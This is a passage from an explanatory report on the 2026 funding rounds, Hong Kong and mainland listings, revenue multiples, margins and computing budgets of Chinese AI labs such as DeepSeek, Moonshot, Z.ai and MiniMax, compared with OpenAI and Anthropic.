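| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| By early October 2026 | not given | about $50 billion |

The February and May figures come from Caixin, and the later ones from Bloomberg reports in The Straits Times, *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* and *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. The valuation in the first headline is in Singapore dollars.

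Sources sometimes disagree on these valuations. Fortune (2026) reports a $10 billion valuation for a January round, while Caixin reports $8 billion for one that closed in late February. TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) implies a starting valuation of about $5 billion, not $4 billion. One reason is that rounds overlap. Wang Jie, who has invested in Moonshot, told Caixin that many Chinese companies have one round closing, another under review and a third in early talks, at valuations that can differ by as much as threefold. Moonshot opened a new round at $17 billion immediately after closing the February one, and raised the valuation to $18 billion within half a month.

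Reports of Moonshot's valuation in its summer round differ because some include the new money and some don't. The Business Times' *China's Moonshot AI in talks on pre-IPO funds at US$50 billion value* gives $31.5 billion, which excludes it. Adding the $3.5 billion Moonshot raised brings the valuation to $35 billion, so the new investors bought 10% of the company.

Investors had two reasons to pay more. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 17, and it performed nearly as well as the leading American models. Daily sales rose at least sixfold, and the company raised well over the $1–2 billion it had sought. Moonshot also planned to list in Hong Kong, which would probably let private investors sell their shares within months. The last buyers could lose money if public investors value the company at less than $50 billion. In autumn 2026, The Information reported that Chinese regulators had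 opened a data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek, and Bloomberg's sources couldn't say how it might affect the listing.

Moonshot's shareholders are more mixed than DeepSeek's. They include Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, the state-backed China Mobile, a Beijing government AI fund and the dollar funds that Moonshot had to move onshore in 2026.

StepFun is much smaller. Caixin reported that in spring 2026 it was raising nearly $2.5 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the round would give investors about a quarter of the company. Its backers included ZTE, the telecom equipment maker, and Huaqin and Longcheer, which build phones and other devices for well-known brands. China AI Map, an online tracker that adds up announced rounds, puts StepFun's total funding at more than $3.2 billion.

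### What a higher valuation buys

OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Global AI Investment*. The table compares that round with Anthropic's last two private rounds and the Chinese labs' rounds. Valuations include the money raised in the round, though this is an assumption for OpenAI and StepFun.

| Round | Raised ($ billions) | Post-money valuation ($ billions) | Share sold |
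|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 122 | 852 | 14% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 30 | 380 | 8% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | 965 | 7% |
| DeepSeek, June 2026 | 7.6 | 52 | 15% |
| DeepSeek, autumn 2026 | 15.7 | 90 | 17% |
| Moonshot, July 2026 | 3.5 | 35 | 10% |
| StepFun, spring 2026 | 2.5 | 10 | 25% |

OpenAI and DeepSeek each sold about a seventh of the company, OpenAI in March and DeepSeek in June, but OpenAI raised 16 times as much. DeepSeek's two rounds raised $23 billion, and the new shares make up about 29% of the company. Anthropic's last three private rounds raised $108 billion and diluted its earlier owners by about 20%.

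The gap in valuations has kept growing. In early October, Nasdaq Private Market, where investors trade shares in unlisted companies, valued OpenAI at $954 billion and Anthropic at $1.32 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI was also considering raising up to $30 billion more. The full amount would be nearly twice DeepSeek's autumn round and would give investors about 3% of OpenAI.

Suppose that in the autumn DeepSeek had tried to raise $81 billion, the amount Anthropic raised in its November listing. At a pre-money valuation of $75 billion, the new investors would have owned

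81 ÷ (75 + 81) = 52%

of the company, and Liang's stake would have fallen from 81.65% to about 39%. He could have kept control through the partnership's votes, but more than half of any future profit would have belonged to the newcomers. At OpenAI's March valuation, raising the same sum would have cost about 9% of the company.

DeepSeek would also have struggled to raise $81 billion, which is more than all Chinese start-ups together raised in the first half of 2026, by PitchBook's count. To raise that much by selling only the 17.4% stake it sold in the autumn, it would have needed a post-money valuation of about $465 billion, five times the valuation at which investors bought in.

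## What has happened to Chinese AI labs on the stock market?

Z.ai and MiniMax each went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $6.6 billion. Z.ai's shares rose to more than 25 times their issue price by late June, which valued the company at about $170 billion, then fell 87% from that peak by December 1. MiniMax's shares peaked in March at eight times their issue price and have since fallen below it. Neither company sold more shares until July, so both raised most of their money after their shares had started to fall.

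### Where can a Chinese lab list?

Neither country bars Chinese AI labs from listing in New York, but few would now try. Beijing requires a security review before a company with more than a million users lists abroad, and a lab with a popular chatbot easily passes that number. American exchanges have become stricter with Chinese companies. Z.ai had another reason to stay away because Washington put it on a trade blacklist in 2025. Beijing also steers technology companies toward markets closer to home, partly to depend less on American capital, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qwen boss says Chinese AI models have 'less than 20%' chance*.

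Hong Kong has taken New York's place as a listing venue for Chinese AI companies, and Tng and George describe it as the dominant one. It has its own currency, tied to the US dollar, and foreigners can trade there freely. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said the company chose the city because it wants to expand abroad, starting with Hong Kong and Southeast Asia, according to ABC Color's *La china Zhipu AI lidera ronda de salidas a bolsa* (2026). Z.ai listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which lets specialist technology companies go public before they make a profit if experienced outside investors have already backed them. Initial public offerings (IPOs) in Hong Kong had raised $52.3 billion in 2026 by late November, the most in six years, according to *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

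On the mainland, the main choice is the STAR Market, which the Shanghai exchange opened in 2019 for technology companies. It has always accepted some loss-making companies if their expected value and their revenue or research spending are high enough. One route requires no revenue, only an expected value of at least 4 billion yuan ($600 million) and a product that has passed an important milestone. Drug developers were almost the only companies to use it until June 2025, when the China Securities Regulatory Commission opened it to AI companies. The regulator also created a separate tier for companies that have yet to earn a profit. Two loss-making designers of AI chips, Moore Threads and MetaX, listed on the STAR Market that December, and their shares more than doubled on the first day. In June 2026, Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) reported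 that Beijing planned to ease the requirements for AI companies further.

Z.ai and MiniMax both want to list in Shanghai as well. Z.ai hopes to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) there.

### The January listings

Z.ai began trading on January 8. It sold 37.4 million shares, about 8.5% of the company, at HK$116.20 each and raised HK$4.3 billion, or $558 million at HK$7.8 to the dollar, the rate used for all conversions below. NDTV Profit's *China’s OpenAI Rival Zhipu Debuts In HK After $558 Million IPO* reports that small investors applied for more than 1,159 times the shares set aside for them.

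MiniMax listed a day later at HK$165, the top of its price range, and its shares closed at HK$345. NDTV Profit reports that it raised $619 million, while ITHome's *曾暴涨 7 倍，大模型企业 MiniMax 股价跌破 IPO 发行价* (2026) gives HK$5.54 billion ($710 million). The larger figure probably includes the extra shares that underwriters, the banks that run a listing, may buy at the issue price, since it is 15% higher and 15% is the usual limit on those shares.

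### The rise and the fall

MiniMax peaked first, in March, when investors were excited about AI applications. Z.ai peaked in June, after a steep fall. Its shares reached HK$1,993 on May 29, but both companies then lost nearly half their value in two weeks, despite joining the Hang Seng Tech Index on June 8, according to Caixin's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026). On June 15, Z.ai made its GLM-5.2 model available to all users, and its shares rose by as much as 48% in a day. They reached a record HK$2,980 on June 26, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* (2026). That is 2,465% above the issue price. Many reports give a gain of 2,000%, a figure from a few days earlier.

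The peaks and October lows in the table are the highest and lowest prices during the day, and the values are the price multiplied by the number of shares at the time.

| | Z.ai share price | Z.ai value | MiniMax share price | MiniMax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue, January | HK$116.20 | $6.6bn | HK$165 | $6.6bn |
| Peak | HK$2,980 (June 26) | $170bn | HK$1,330 (March) | $53bn |
| Close on the day the first lock-ups ended, July | HK$1,825 | $104bn | HK$297.40 | $12bn |
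| Low on October 22 | HK$447 | $28bn | HK$159.10 | $7bn |
| Latest | HK$379.20 (December 1) | $24bn | about HK$95 (November) | $4bn |

Securities Times' *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) gives the October prices. *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), from the German site AktienCheck, gives Z.ai's December price and reports that the shares fell almost 6% the next day. Z.ai is still worth more than three times its value at listing.

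MiniMax's latest share price, about HK$95 in November, is an estimate based on the fortune of its founder, Yan Junjie. Forbes put his fortune at $959.5 million that month, down from $12.6 billion at the peak, according to AzerNEWS's *China's MiniMax founder loses over 90% of fortune as AI competition intensifies*. The estimate assumes that nearly all of his fortune is the 79.1 million MiniMax shares he held in July. In early December, the shares rose 19% in one day after users of the social network X claimed early access to a new model, M4, as Leung reported in The Standard.

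Reports differ on when MiniMax fell below its issue price. The Straits Times gives November, but Securities Times, ITHome and an earlier Bloomberg report give October 22. The price may have recovered in between.

### Why the prices moved so far

Of the 37.4 million shares Z.ai sold in January, 25.7 million went to cornerstone investors, who agree before a listing to buy a fixed amount and usually promise not to sell for six months. Earlier shareholders couldn't sell either. That left a free float, the portion of shares that can be traded, of 2.67% of the company, according to Caixin's *智谱IPO禁售期满反升13% 如何看待港股解禁潮？* (2026).

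At the June peak, those roughly 12 million shares were worth about $4.5 billion, and trading in them set the price that valued the whole company at $170 billion. Investors who wanted to own a Chinese model developer had only two to choose from, and anyone investing $1 billion in Z.ai had to buy more than a fifth of the float. Investors who thought the price was too high could do little about it, because they had to borrow shares to bet against them and few holders had any to lend.

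MiniMax's float was also small. Cornerstone investors held 16.5 million of the 33.6 million shares it sold, which left about 17 million, or 5% of the company, free to trade.

The first lock-ups at Z.ai and MiniMax, the periods when certain shareholders may not sell, ended in the same week in July. On July 8, Z.ai's tradable shares roughly tripled, to about 8% of the company, and its share price rose 13%. Investors holding nearly 70% of the newly freed shares had said they would keep them, according to Caixin's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026). On July 9, more than 48% of MiniMax's shares became tradable at once, about ten times as many as had been trading, and the price fell 18%, according to The Standard's *MiniMax plans to issue $6.5 billion of guaranteed convertible bonds, Bloomberg reports*.

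A third company, the software maker Manycore Tech, followed the same pattern in October. It listed in Hong Kong in April, and the lock-up on 93% of its shares ended on October 19. The next day its managers promised not to sell for a year, but the shares still lost more than half their value that month.

The end of the lock-ups can't explain the whole fall. MiniMax's shares had already dropped 73% from their peak by July 8, the day before its lock-up ended. Some investors probably sold early because they knew more shares were coming, but the shares also fell heavily in June, when MiniMax halved the price of its main model, M3. Z.ai's shares lost another 57% between July 8 and September 11, when no large lock-up ended.

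Competition probably hurt the shares more over those months. Chinese labs kept cutting their prices, but OpenAI and Anthropic cut theirs too, which reduced the Chinese models' cost advantage. New models from Z.ai in September and MiniMax in October didn't raise either company's share price. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*, another Bloomberg report, quotes Alex Liu of Bank of America, who thinks the number of AI labs in China, now ten or more, will fall but can't yet tell which will survive. JPMorgan analysts expect AI models and applications to turn a profit around 2028.

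In January 2027, early investors will be able to sell about 178 million more Z.ai shares and 25 million more MiniMax shares. Z.ai's float is now about 79 million shares, including those the company has sold since January, so it would more than triple again.

### Did the labs sell at high prices?

A high share price brings a company no money until it sells new shares. Hong Kong bars newly listed companies from doing so for six months, so Z.ai could not sell at its June peak, and MiniMax had to wait almost four months after its own peak. Both announced sales as soon as the ban ended, Z.ai on July 9 and MiniMax on July 10, and Z.ai sold again in September.

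| | Price per share | Money raised | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, January listing | HK$116.20 | $0.6bn | 8.5% |
| Z.ai, July shares | about HK$1,550 | $4.0bn | about 4% |
| Z.ai, September shares | HK$714 | $2.0bn | 4.5% |
| Z.ai, September convertible bonds | HK$892.50 | $3.0bn | 5.4% if converted |
| MiniMax, January listing | HK$165 | $0.7bn | 10.7% |
| MiniMax, July shares | HK$268 | $1.2bn | 10.2% |
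| MiniMax, July convertible bonds | HK$335 | $0.8bn | 5.3% if converted |

The terms come from Yicai Global, Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* (2026) and MiniMax's *根据一般授权完成配售35,600,000股新A类股份* (2026), a filing with the Hong Kong exchange. The price of Z.ai's July shares is an estimate based on the growth in its share count.

Z.ai benefited from the boom even though it didn't sell shares at the peak. In July it raised seven times as much as in January by selling about half as large a stake in the company. MiniMax sold 35.6 million shares in July for $1.2 billion, at a price 80% below its peak. At the peak price, the same shares would have brought in $6.1 billion.

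Together the two labs have raised about $12 billion since January. By mid-September, Z.ai had spent all the money from its listing and nearly 35% of what it raised in July, which is about $1.4 billion in two months. It told investors that its costs had grown faster than it expected.

The share sales also pushed prices down. New shares dilute the existing owners, and buyers of large blocks expect a discount. In its September sale, Z.ai priced the shares 10% below the previous close, and the market price fell 9% on the next trading day, almost to the discounted price.

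The companies may have to repay their convertible bonds. Holders will swap them for shares only if the shares are worth more than the price in the table. Z.ai's bonds fall due in September 2027, and its shares would have to rise 135% from their December 1 close to reach that price. If they don't, Z.ai will owe its bondholders 20.1 billion yuan ($3.0 billion), about an eighth of the company's current value. MiniMax's bonds also fall due in 2027, and the debt is about a fifth of the company's estimated November value.

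### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, in the largest IPO on record. Reports give its size as $81 billion, $93.5 billion, $107.3 billion or $119.5 billion. All four figures are correct because each counts different parts of the deal. Every share in it sold for $83.

| | Shares (millions) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| New shares from Anthropic | 956.4 | $79.4bn |
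| Shares from its seven co-founders | 23.6 | $2.0bn |
| **Base offering** | **980** | **$81.3bn** |
| Extra shares for the underwriters | 147 | $12.2bn |
| **Whole public offering** | **1,127** | **$93.5bn** |
| Private sale to seven technology companies | 313 | $26.0bn |
| **Total** | **1,440** | **$119.5bn** |

The $107.3 billion figure combines the base offering and the private sale, as in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*, which came out before the underwriters bought the extra shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that they had bought all of them. Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees, since the co-founders kept the proceeds from their own shares, according to figures in Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026).

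Investors had already promised some of that money. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of shares in the private sale, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) explains that Google's purchase counts toward an investment it had promised earlier. The chipmaker AMD's $2.5 billion also counts toward an earlier promise.

Anthropic sold about 8% of itself, nearly the same share as Z.ai sold in January, and raised about 210 times as much. Its public offering alone raised 1.8 times as much as all of Hong Kong's IPOs had in 2026 by late November. Even a Chinese lab that investors valued as highly as Anthropic would struggle to raise that much in Hong Kong.

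Investors had ordered almost seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer, and the first trade on November 19 was at $111.50. The shares closed that day at $97, fell 8.5% the next day and dropped below $83 on November 24, the fourth day of trading. They fell as low as $73.85 on November 25, then recovered to a record $122.18 on December 3, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, a Reuters report. They last traded at $126.00 on December 4, 52% above the issue price, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*.

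Reports of Anthropic's market value use two measures. Reuters put it at about $1.63 trillion on December 3. Bloomberg had reported $1.8 trillion after the first day of trading, even though the share price was a fifth lower then. Bloomberg's figure is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. On that basis, Anthropic was worth about $2.3 trillion on December 4.

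Anthropic's float is also small, with the 1.127 billion shares in its public offering making up about 8% of those outstanding, so the forces that moved Z.ai's price could also move Anthropic's. MarketBeat expects a first lock-up to end on December 15, which would let more holders sell. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares.

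### The next Chinese listings

DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun also hope to go public, but market conditions have worsened. Chinese technology shares have lost $1.7 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper describes Anthropic's listing as a catalyst for a sell-off in AI shares, but the listing can't have started the slide, because the Nasdaq-100 had already fallen 4.4% in the week before.

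Regulators have also become more cautious. In November, the Financial Times, citing three unnamed people, reported that the China Securities Regulatory Commission had informally told investment banks to pause IPOs. Thea Jamison, who runs the New York firm Change Global Investment, said the commission and its Hong Kong counterpart had both asked banks to improve the quality of their deals. She doesn't expect enthusiasm for Chinese listings to return until the market's mood improves.

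A pause on the mainland would affect DeepSeek most. In September it hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), and it is aiming for early 2027. CITIC Securities then became a shareholder by investing in DeepSeek's autumn round. That round brought in $15.7 billion, so DeepSeek has enough money to wait. When it lists, its float may be small for years, since most outside investors in its first round agreed not to sell for five years.

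Z.ai has less time because its bonds fall due in September, and a long delay to its Shanghai listing could leave it without the $2.2 billion the listing was to raise.

Moonshot wants to raise up to $5 billion in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. It filed confidentially with the exchange around the start of September, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026), though the company declined to comment. The mainland regulator must also accept its filing, even though the listing would be in Hong Kong. Price may be the harder problem, because investors in Moonshot's last private round valued it at about $50 billion, roughly twice Z.ai's current market value. If Moonshot lists below $50 billion, those investors will start with a loss.

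StepFun is considering a much smaller sale of about $500 million.

Kieron Poon, an investment director at Aberdeen Investments, thinks Anthropic's listing could help all three, because investors now have a public price and published accounts to compare them with. Listing all three would also end the scarcity that lifted Z.ai and MiniMax shares. At their latest private valuations, DeepSeek and Moonshot are together worth about $140 billion, five times as much as the two listed labs. If Moonshot keeps to its timetable, it will be selling shares in the same quarter that Z.ai's early investors become free to sell theirs.

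## Are Chinese labs priced higher or lower than American ones?

American labs are worth far more in total, but for most of 2026 investors paid more per dollar of revenue for the leading Chinese labs. By December that was true only of the private ones, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which still have much higher revenue multiples than OpenAI or Anthropic. The multiples of Z.ai and MiniMax, which are publicly traded, have fallen below the American ones.

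The four largest Chinese labs in this comparison are priced higher than OpenAI and Anthropic relative to revenue, though their total valuation is much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $2.6 trillion, roughly 15 times as much as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined, but they have about 32 times the annual recurring revenue (ARR). The Chinese labs are therefore worth about 41 times their combined ARR, compared with about 20 times for the two American labs.

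### The September comparison

In September 2026, Rhodium Group estimated the combined ARR of seven Chinese developers at about $10.7 billion, about a tenth of the $105 billion it estimated for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The table takes Rhodium's figures from ifeng and Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). Kuaishou's ARR is the seven-company total minus the ARR of the other six.

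| | ARR ($ billions) | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 34 |
| ByteDance | 4.0 | |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | |
| Z.ai | 1.6 | 46 |
| Moonshot | 1.0 | 50 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | not given |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 163 |
| Kuaishou | about 0.4 | |

Rhodium Group called the valuations of Moonshot and DeepSeek exorbitant relative to their revenue, but MiniMax was already an exception. Its shares traded at HK$314 on August 27, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). At that price, the company was worth about $14 billion, or 18 times its ARR.

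The American multiples don't match the American ARR in the table. At 34 times its $40 billion ARR, OpenAI would be worth $1.36 trillion, far above the $852 billion valuation of its March round. Rhodium Group most likely divided the spring valuations by revenue at the time. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May, divided by the ARR of about $45 billion that Caixin reported that month, gives 21. OpenAI's multiple of 34 would fit an ARR of $25 billion in March.

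With the September ARR and Nasdaq Private Market's early-October prices, the multiples become 24 for OpenAI and 20 for Anthropic. Z.ai and Moonshot were then about twice as expensive per dollar of revenue as either American lab, and DeepSeek was about seven times as expensive.

### The same calculation in December

Z.ai's ratio of market value to ARR has changed the most. At its June peak, the company was worth about 170 times the $1 billion ARR it reached in July. On September 16, it told investors that its ARR had reached $1.8 billion, according to Eastmoney's *刚刚，智谱更新了ARR*. The multiple was 11 on November 20, when the share price was HK$323.60 according to National Business Daily's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026), and 13 at the December 1 close, when the company was worth $24 billion.

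| | Value | ARR ($ billions) | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $90 billion (October round) | 0.5 (March–August) | 180 |
| Moonshot | about $50 billion (early October) | 1.0 (March–August) | 50 |
| Anthropic | about $1.7 trillion (December 4) | 80 (end of October) | 21 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion (March round) | 50 (end of November) | 17 |
| Z.ai | $24 billion (December 1) | 1.8 (September) | 13 |
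| MiniMax | about $4 billion (November) | 0.8 (August) | 5 |

Anthropic's multiple is 29 on its fully diluted value, and OpenAI's is 19 at the October price of $954 billion. Neither change affects the order of the labs much. The September finding no longer holds for the two listed Chinese labs.

MiniMax is even cheaper once its cash is counted. It had more than $3 billion in cash in August, according to Now Finance's *稀宇科技:未來ARR增長續由模型能力提升推動*, and it owes about $0.8 billion on its convertible bonds. The difference is about half of the company's value in November. Investors were therefore paying only about $2 billion for its models, staff and customers, or somewhat more if it has spent much of the cash since August.

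The private multiples would probably be lower if DeepSeek and Moonshot shares traded every day. DeepSeek's investors bought at a price set in August, and Z.ai's shares have lost about two-thirds of their value since the start of September. At Z.ai's current multiple, Moonshot would need an ARR of $3.8 billion to be worth $50 billion, and DeepSeek would need $6.8 billion to be worth $90 billion.

### How far can ARR be trusted?

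The ARR figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot are at least three months old, and these companies can grow a lot in that time. Z.ai's ARR went from $100 million to $1 billion in five months, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026). At that pace, a three-month-old figure is about a quarter of the current one. Moonshot's sales jumped after it released Kimi K3 in July, so its actual multiple could be well below 50 if its ARR figure predates the release.

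MiniMax's ARR, like Anthropic's, is much higher than the revenue it has already earned. Its ARR of $800 million in August means it took in about $67 million that month, more than half of the $116.6 million that The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* reports for the first half of the year.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and almost 20% below its own forecast for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in UDN's *OpenAI營收成長停滯打擊市場信心 AI鏈又引爆賣壓*. Investors who had priced in the forecast were in effect paying a higher multiple of revenue than they thought.

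Companies also choose what to count. Z.ai's $1.6 billion for August covered only its paid model service, while the $1.8 billion it announced in September covered its whole business, so the increase isn't all growth. Kieron Poon, the Aberdeen investment director, told The Straits Times that Anthropic's listing, perhaps followed by OpenAI's, should make reporting standards more alike.

### What could justify a high multiple?

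The best reason to pay more for Chinese labs is their faster growth. Z.ai's ARR rose more than twentyfold between January and August. It grew from $100 million to $1 billion in five months, which took Anthropic 15. MiniMax's ARR passed $150 million in February, according to ACN Newswire's *MiniMax官宣向AI平台型公司迈进 ARR超1.5亿美金夯实底盘* (2026), and was more than five times that by August. At current valuations, Moonshot's ARR would have to grow about 2.4 times to bring its multiple down to Anthropic's. DeepSeek's would have to grow more than eightfold, which is less implausible than it sounds because the lab has barely tried to sell its models.

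Growth from a small base is weaker evidence than growth from a large one, though. Anthropic added about $35 billion of ARR between May and the end of October, roughly three times the total that all seven Chinese developers had reached by August. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Even so, the investment bank William Blair thought the listing fairly cheap. The bank calculated that the top of the original price range was seven to eight times Anthropic's expected 2027 revenue, compared with a median of 11 for similar companies that were growing far more slowly, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). At the December 4 price, Anthropic's multiple would be about 12.

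Z.ai and MiniMax were priced high partly because few Chinese labs were publicly listed, but that scarcity is fading as DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun prepare to list. Investors' hopes of state support may still raise DeepSeek's price, although Rhodium Group expects the state to keep favoring chips over labs.

### Low margins

A dollar of revenue is worth less to a Chinese lab than to an American one because the Chinese lab keeps less of it. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for a lab is mostly the computing power used to answer users. Research and training costs are not subtracted. Rhodium Group estimates gross margins of about 65% for Anthropic, 45% for DeepSeek in July, and 26% for Z.ai and 18% for MiniMax in the first half of 2026.

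Dividing a lab's revenue multiple by its gross margin gives the price investors pay for each dollar of its yearly gross profit, the money it has left for research.

| | Revenue multiple | Gross margin | Value ÷ yearly gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 180 | 45% | 400 |
| Z.ai | 13 | 26% | 51 |
| Anthropic | 21 | 65% | 33 |
| MiniMax | 5 | 18% | 30 |

By this measure, Z.ai is still more expensive than Anthropic, even on Anthropic's fully diluted value (44), and MiniMax is priced about the same as Anthropic. The margins are several months older than the prices, so the comparison between Z.ai and Anthropic could change with the next accounts.

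Z.ai's margin has fallen because its cloud service has grown. In the first half of 2025, the company earned a 59.1% margin on systems installed for banks, government agencies and state companies, and lost a little money on its cloud service, according to China Innovation Watch. The cloud service was then 15% of revenue. A year later, cloud revenue had grown more than 27 times, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026), and most of the ARR that investors are paying for comes from that business. MiniMax's margin doubled to 25.4% in 2025 but fell back to 17.9% in the first half of 2026.

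Neither lab's gross profit comes close to paying for new models. MiniMax made $20.8 million of gross profit in the first half and spent $296.9 million on research and development, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Anthropic nearly broke even in the third quarter after paying for its research.

### Low prices

Chinese labs charge much less for similar work. Most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for $0.04 to $0.50, compared with $1 to $2 for the most expensive GPT models and $2 to $4 for the top Claude models, according to figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in the Rhodium study, as reported by Expansión. Usage is therefore a poor guide to revenue. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese models processed 46.4% of the text and Anthropic's only 14.8%, yet Anthropic received more than half of the money.

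Labs can charge low prices and still earn high margins. DeepSeek's gross margin on its paid service for developers was about 83% in July, close to Anthropic's, because its models are cheap to run. Its company-wide margin is 45%. Chinese labs can also raise prices. Z.ai increased the price of its GLM models by about 83% in the first quarter, and usage still grew by about 400%.

American labs are meanwhile cutting their prices. OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut that of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, a much smaller discount than the ranges above suggest. If prices keep converging, Chinese labs will need better models as well as low prices to keep their customers.

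### Models that others can sell

Most Chinese labs release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. A cloud company can host Kimi or GLM, charge its customers and usually pay the lab nothing, so the lab's ARR understates how much people use its models. Optimistic investors expect the use that labs aren't paid for now to earn them revenue later, and the high multiples make sense only if much of it does.

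The labs have begun trying to collect a share of what cloud companies earn from hosting their models. In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about taking up to 30% of their income from hosting Kimi K3, though the parties still had to agree on how to audit usage and who could see the data. Z.ai has already signed revenue-sharing deals with several large cloud companies in China and abroad and was due to start counting the income in October, according to cnfol's *智谱年末ARR指引上调25%至30亿美元* (2026). It also raised its ARR target for the end of the year from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. If it reaches that target and its share price doesn't move, it will trade at 8 times ARR.

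These deals could also improve margins, because the cloud company pays for the chips. But to bring its multiple down from 50 to 20 through hosting fees alone, Moonshot would need another $1.5 billion a year. At a 30% share, that would require the cloud companies to sell $5 billion of Kimi a year.

### The big technology companies

ByteDance and Alibaba earn more from AI models than any independent Chinese lab, but they have no comparable multiple because investors value each company as a whole, mostly for its profits from advertising, shopping and cloud computing, as they do with Google and Meta.

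Investors valued companies that only do AI very differently from diversified ones like Alibaba and Baidu. At the close on June 22, Z.ai was worth about HK$1.1 trillion ($141 billion), nearly half as much as Alibaba and about three times as much as Baidu, according to UDN's *「全球大模型第一股」智譜股價 半年漲20倍*. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan ($108 million).

Applying Z.ai's multiple to Alibaba's models illustrates how much investor sentiment has changed. At September's 46 times ARR, Alibaba's model business would have been worth about $110 billion, more than a third of Alibaba's total market value in June. At 13 times ARR, it would be worth about $32 billion. At the same multiple, ByteDance's model business would be worth about $53 billion, barely more than Moonshot's valuation in the autumn, although ByteDance has four times Moonshot's ARR.

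## How much can Chinese companies spend on computing power, and what does it buy?

Chinese companies will spend about 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI equipment and data centers in 2026, a little over a sixth of the American total. The independent labs mostly rent their computing power from larger companies, and their budgets are an even smaller fraction of the American labs'. In the first half of the year, Z.ai and MiniMax each spent about a twentieth as much on research as Anthropic spent on computing power for its research and internal use. They can still afford a large training run, which costs about $140 million, but they can't afford to run nearly as many experiments, repeat as many runs or serve as many users as Anthropic can.

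### The building plans

Rhodium Group based its forecast on a survey of 13 companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, three state telecom operators, Z.ai, MiniMax and four data center operators. The total must also include ByteDance, which isn't one of the 13, because Rhodium Group names ByteDance's increased spending plan as the biggest source of this year's growth. AI capital spending grew 33% in 2025, and Rhodium Group expects it to grow 103% in 2026 and 39% in 2027. It puts the 2027 total at "over 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion)", but the growth rate and the dollar amount both imply about 1.3 trillion yuan.

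The table adds estimates by the rating agency Moody's, from Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, and by the investment firm Capital Group, from Lee. Both cover all capex by big technology companies. Rhodium Group counts only AI capex but includes more companies.

| Capex, $ billions | China 2025 | China 2026 | China 2027 | US 2026 | US ÷ China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
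| Rhodium Group | 69 | 139 | 193 | about 800 | 5.8 |
| Moody's | 65 | 140 | 165 | over 785 | 5.6 |
| Capital Group | 57 | 118 | not given | 791 | 6.7 |

The gap was wider in 2025, with a ratio of 7.5 by Capital Group's figures. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), quotes a Rhodium Group estimate of about ten for data centers alone.

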